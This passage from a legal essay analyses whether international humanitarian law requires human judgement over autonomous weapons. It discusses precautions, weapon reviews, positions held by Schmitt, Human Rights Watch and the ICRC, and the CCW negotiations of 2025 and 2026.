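Weizmann cites Sassòli's answer that feasibility depends on the options open to humans, not on what the machine can do. If the commander could have used a remotely piloted drone whose operator would have seen the convoy, the check was feasible. This extends Boothby's point about doubtful targets to precautions in general. But Sassòli also thinks states need to redefine feasibility for attacks with autonomous weapons.

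The ICRC came to a similar conclusion in 2025. In its view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another weapon would have made feasible, such as giving a warning or allowing a person to intervene before the strike. The attacker may therefore have to use the other weapon. A technical feature such as self-deactivation also does not fulfil the duty by itself.

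Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban, go almost as far. They think an attacker may use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available system could achieve the same military result with less civilian harm. They would also require attackers to send a surveillance drone ahead if this was feasible and would measurably improve identification. But they don't consider it feasible if the danger to the drone outweighs the improvement, or if the drone is needed against more valuable targets elsewhere. For an army short of drones, these exceptions could cover a large share of its attacks.

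Weizmann also reports the argument that some precautions may be possible only with autonomous weapons. Sassòli observes that people often kill to avoid being killed, whereas a robot has no survival instinct and can delay using force until the last moment. A munition with better sensors and software could have circled until the convoy drove away. Schmitt and Thurnher add that an autonomous weapon might carry non-lethal arms or have better sensors than the crewed systems available. In that case, a ban could leave attackers with lawful weapons that kill more civilians.

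A remotely piloted drone can also wait without putting a crew at risk, so waiting does not by itself require autonomy. The argument for autonomy is strongest if the enemy is jamming the link between drone and pilot, or if events move too fast for a person to react.

The duty to take precautions can therefore count for or against an autonomous weapon, depending on the alternatives. Jonathan Herbach argued in 2012 that the duty rules out "autonomous combat robots" because nobody could gauge how well they would avoid harming civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher reject this. His claim does seem too broad, since a commander can gauge the risk quite well for a weapon that fires only at missiles in mid-ocean.

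For weapons without an override, the ICRC's view on choosing between autonomous weapons may matter more. The ICRC holds that the duty to minimise civilian harm may sometimes require an attacker to choose one that a person can quickly deactivate. If the commander in the example also had an otherwise identical munition with an override, and the enemy was not jamming that munition's link, it is hard to see how launching the one without an override could be lawful.

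## Whether the law requires a human to judge

Critics of autonomous weapons make two claims about judgement, often without separating them. The first, which I call the capability claim, is that machines cannot yet make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions demand. The second, the authority claim, is that the law requires humans to make those judgements, however good machines become at them.

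Better technology could refute the capability claim but not the authority claim. If engineers built a weapon that could tell fighters from guards in a crowded market more reliably than any soldier, people who objected only to the limits of machines would have to drop that objection. People who think the law requires a human to judge would still consider using it unlawful.

The authority claim also has a strict and a loose form. Under the strict form, a human must judge each target shortly before the weapon strikes it, which would outlaw every weapon that fits Weizmann's definition. Under the loose form, a human must judge that the attack will be lawful, but may do so before activating the weapon and without knowing exactly what it will hit.

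### Weizmann's conclusion

Weizmann asserts the capability claim for complex settings but leaves open the authority claim, that only humans may judge. She writes that the weapons themselves would need to "make judgements that comply with IHL". Taken literally, this lets a machine judge if it does so well enough. She also has humans assess proportionality before launch, but because the weighing is so hard to automate, and that reason would disappear if engineers solved the problem.

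Weizmann concludes on page 27 that lawful use may be possible in "low-clutter and static environments", where there are few objects that sensors could confuse with the target and little changes during the attack. She thinks compliance is much harder among civilians, and that states should hold back until they can demonstrate it.

Low clutter makes targets easier to recognise, while a static setting keeps the commander's assessment valid for longer. The farmland in the howitzer example had little clutter at 06:00, but it was not static, and the convoy arrived 40 minutes later.

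Weizmann's advice to wait makes most sense if a machine could one day comply with the law. Under the strict form of the authority claim, no demonstration of a machine's skill would make its use comply. Her conclusion therefore fits poorly with the strict form, although she does not say so. Her advice also places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

### Legal review and conditions of use

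Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Because of the word "some", a review can restrict a weapon's use as well as approve or reject the weapon outright. Reviewers might approve one for use against warships on the open sea, for an hour at most, and forbid its use near a coast. Weizmann discusses these reviews on pages 17 to 19. A state could use them to turn her general answer about simple settings into orders that its commanders must follow.

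Much of the evidence reviewers need has to come from tests. Testers can measure how far an ordinary bomb lands from its aim point, and the result will hold fairly well in war. But an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on whatever its sensors encounter, and no test range can reproduce all of that. Even in a single setting, testers need about 3,000 engagements without an error to show with 95% confidence that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. The result holds only for similar conditions, and enemy decoys or a software update could invalidate it. Simple, static settings are therefore easier both to test for and for the weapon to handle.

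Software that keeps learning makes the problem worse, since a weapon in the field may no longer behave as it did when reviewers tested it. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or engages targets. It also considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it does.

Predicting what a weapon will do seems more important here than explaining why it does it. A commander who knows from thousands of trials how a weapon behaves in certain conditions can direct it at a target, even if nobody can trace how the software reached each result. But those trials provide little evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, where an explanation might help.

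It may also be unclear what reviewers have to examine. In September 2026 a group of government experts under the CCW defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, points out that states might therefore have to review sensors and analysis software that are not weapons, merely because they could feed data to one. It is not clear whether the experts intended this.

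A treaty can also set conditions for the weapon's design. Weizmann's example is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty against bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. The treaty does not count a munition as a cluster munition if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each of them:

- weighs more than four kilograms
- is designed to detect and engage a single target object
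- has electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation.

Engineers can check most of these conditions in a workshop, which is far easier than checking whether software weighs civilian harm properly.

A submunition that detects and engages a target by itself is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, yet the states that wrote the treaty chose not to ban it. That choice is hard to reconcile with the view that IHL already requires a human to pick each object a weapon strikes. The ordinary targeting rules still apply, so the exemption does not make every use of the submunition lawful.

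### The case for judging each weapon separately

Schmitt opposes a ban in advance and wants states to assess each system as it appears. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, if it causes unnecessary suffering or if a specific rule bans it. Autonomy alone does not put a weapon in any of these groups.
2. Humans design and program every autonomous weapon and decide to use it, so they remain responsible even if nobody controls a particular strike.
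3. Whether a weapon can comply depends on its design and on where a commander uses it.
4. Legal reviews and the targeting rules already forbid the weapons and uses that fail.
5. A ban would also remove weapons that might spare civilians.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise call it misguided to propose prohibiting these weapons as such. They describe autonomy as developing incrementally, which makes it hard to say at which step a ban should begin.

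The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. The state that wants the weapon also reviews it, usually in secret, and relatively few states are known to have a regular review procedure. The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient on their own.

Every new weapon depends on the same imperfect review system, as Schmitt could reply, but a mistaken review of a rifle usually does less damage because a soldier still chooses each target. If reviewers miss a flaw in the software of a weapon without an override, every copy may repeat the error and nobody can stop an attack once it has begun.

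### The case for a ban

In 2012, Human Rights Watch argued that the targeting rules require an understanding of people and context that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely ever to have. It concluded that states should ban the development, production and use of these weapons before armies had invested too much in them to give them up. It also made arguments about public conscience and about who would answer for unlawful deaths, which depend less on what machines can do.

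The main problem, as with Herbach's argument about precautions, is that the conclusion is broader than the premise, since it also covers weapons used far from any civilian. The premise is also a forecast, and if it proved wrong, this part of the case for a ban would fail.

Human Rights Watch has a good reply to the first point. An army that buys a weapon for the desert can also use it in a city, and a commander under pressure may ignore the conditions that reviewers set. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a list of permitted places. This is a reason for states to make new law, but it does not show that existing law already forbids the weapons.

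Human Rights Watch now relies less on the forecast. It wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force, which machines could not meet by becoming more skilled. In effect, it is asking states to write the authority claim into law.

### The ICRC's change of emphasis

The ICRC's early doubts were mainly about whether machines could make the assessments the rules demand. It held an expert meeting in March 2014, and the full report, *Autonomous weapon systems*, includes a background paper on how IHL applies. Weizmann expressed similar doubts about machines' capability later that year.

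The ICRC reported in May 2014 that only the United States and the United Kingdom had published policies on autonomous weapons. The American policy required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British policy was that weapons would always be under human control. Either government could change its policy without changing the law, and the word "appropriate" in the American policy could allow a human to exercise judgment only before the weapon is activated.

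By October 2025 the ICRC was making the authority claim as well, writing that the targeting rules "presuppose context-specific human judgement". It reasons as follows:

1. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL works only through what people decide and do.
2. Article 57 addresses some of its duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
3. People must therefore determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but nobody can delegate that determination to them.
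4. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, that determination has to cover every possible strike, which is feasible only under strict limits.

Under this loose form of the authority claim, a human may judge before the weapon is activated, so a supervised gun that fires at missiles in empty waters can still be lawful.

The textual argument in the second step is weaker than it may seem. The phrase establishes who must perform the duties, but little about how. A commander who relies on a computer's estimate of civilian casualties is still a person who decides upon an attack. The clause on cancelling attacks does not specify who must cancel them. In 1977 the drafters had little reason to consider any attacker other than a human, so they may have assumed human judgement without meaning to require it.

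Still, it is hard to see how a commander who launches a weapon with no idea what it will hit could fulfil a duty addressed to commanders. On this point, the text supports the loose form of the claim reasonably well, but it gives much less support to the view that a human must approve each strike.

Eric Talbot Jensen takes the opposite view in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (*International Law Studies*, vol. 96, 2020). He finds no requirement of human judgement in present law and, as his title suggests, worries that such a requirement would preserve human mistakes. His argument is the most serious challenge to the ICRC, because the treaties contain no explicit requirement that a human must judge. It is stronger against the strict form of the requirement than against the loose form, since even Schmitt accepts that a human decides to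 use the weapon.

Schmitt and the ICRC are therefore closer on the authority claim than their policies suggest. In both views, a person decides to launch. They differ over how much that person must foresee and how much the person may leave to software working within preset limits.

### Why the ICRC wants new law

The ICRC argues that a new treaty would be useful even if IHL already requires human judgement, because states disagree about which limits follow from existing law and a treaty would give them a common understanding. This is a sensible reason to negotiate, but the same disagreement makes it harder to argue that the requirement is already settled law.

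The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the targets, time, area and number of strikes for other autonomous weapons, and forbid using any autonomous weapon where civilians are present. It would also require effective human supervision, so the ICRC is asking for more than the judgement before activation that it finds in existing law.

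The paper's main precedent is the law governing mines, because it regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A 1907 convention on sea mines required some of them to become harmless soon after the user lost control of them. States first restricted landmines under the CCW in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. A year later most states decided this was not enough for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban them, but anti-vehicle mines remained lawful.

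The landmine precedent supports a stricter rule for weapons that target people, and it shows that conditions on use can fail. But a landmine can stay in the ground for decades after a war, while a loitering munition may fly for only an hour, so time limits that were inadequate for mines might work better for loitering munitions.

The ICRC also wants states to act before anti-personnel autonomous weapons spread. It cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before any army had used such weapons in battle. In its view, the reluctance of military powers to give up weapons before their rivals do has hindered the elimination of anti-personnel mines.

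### What states have agreed

In 2019 the CCW experts affirmed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. In 2022 a group of 70 states emphasised the need for human control, judgement and involvement. The ICRC cites both statements in support of its reading. But human judgement could be essential because machines are not good enough or because the law reserves the decision for people, and the experts' statement is consistent with either explanation.

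The experts later tried to be more precise. At their September 2025 session, they debated what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged them not to weaken the definition in their draft report.

They adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a set of elements for a possible instrument. Its definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", but does not say what part a human must play in using them lawfully. The text apparently became weaker on that question. Phrases about human control and protection were dropped after three years of talks, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the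 South Korean news weekly 한겨레21.

Under the consensus rule, a few objectors can remove wording that the majority wants, so the loss of those phrases does not show that most states reject a requirement of human judgement. It does deprive the ICRC of useful evidence for its reading. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report understates the progress states had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty.

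The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 gave the experts two years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The wording changed on the last night, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account by a supporter of a treaty. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", so the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Because consensus is required, any party can still prevent the CCW from adopting binding rules on human judgement.
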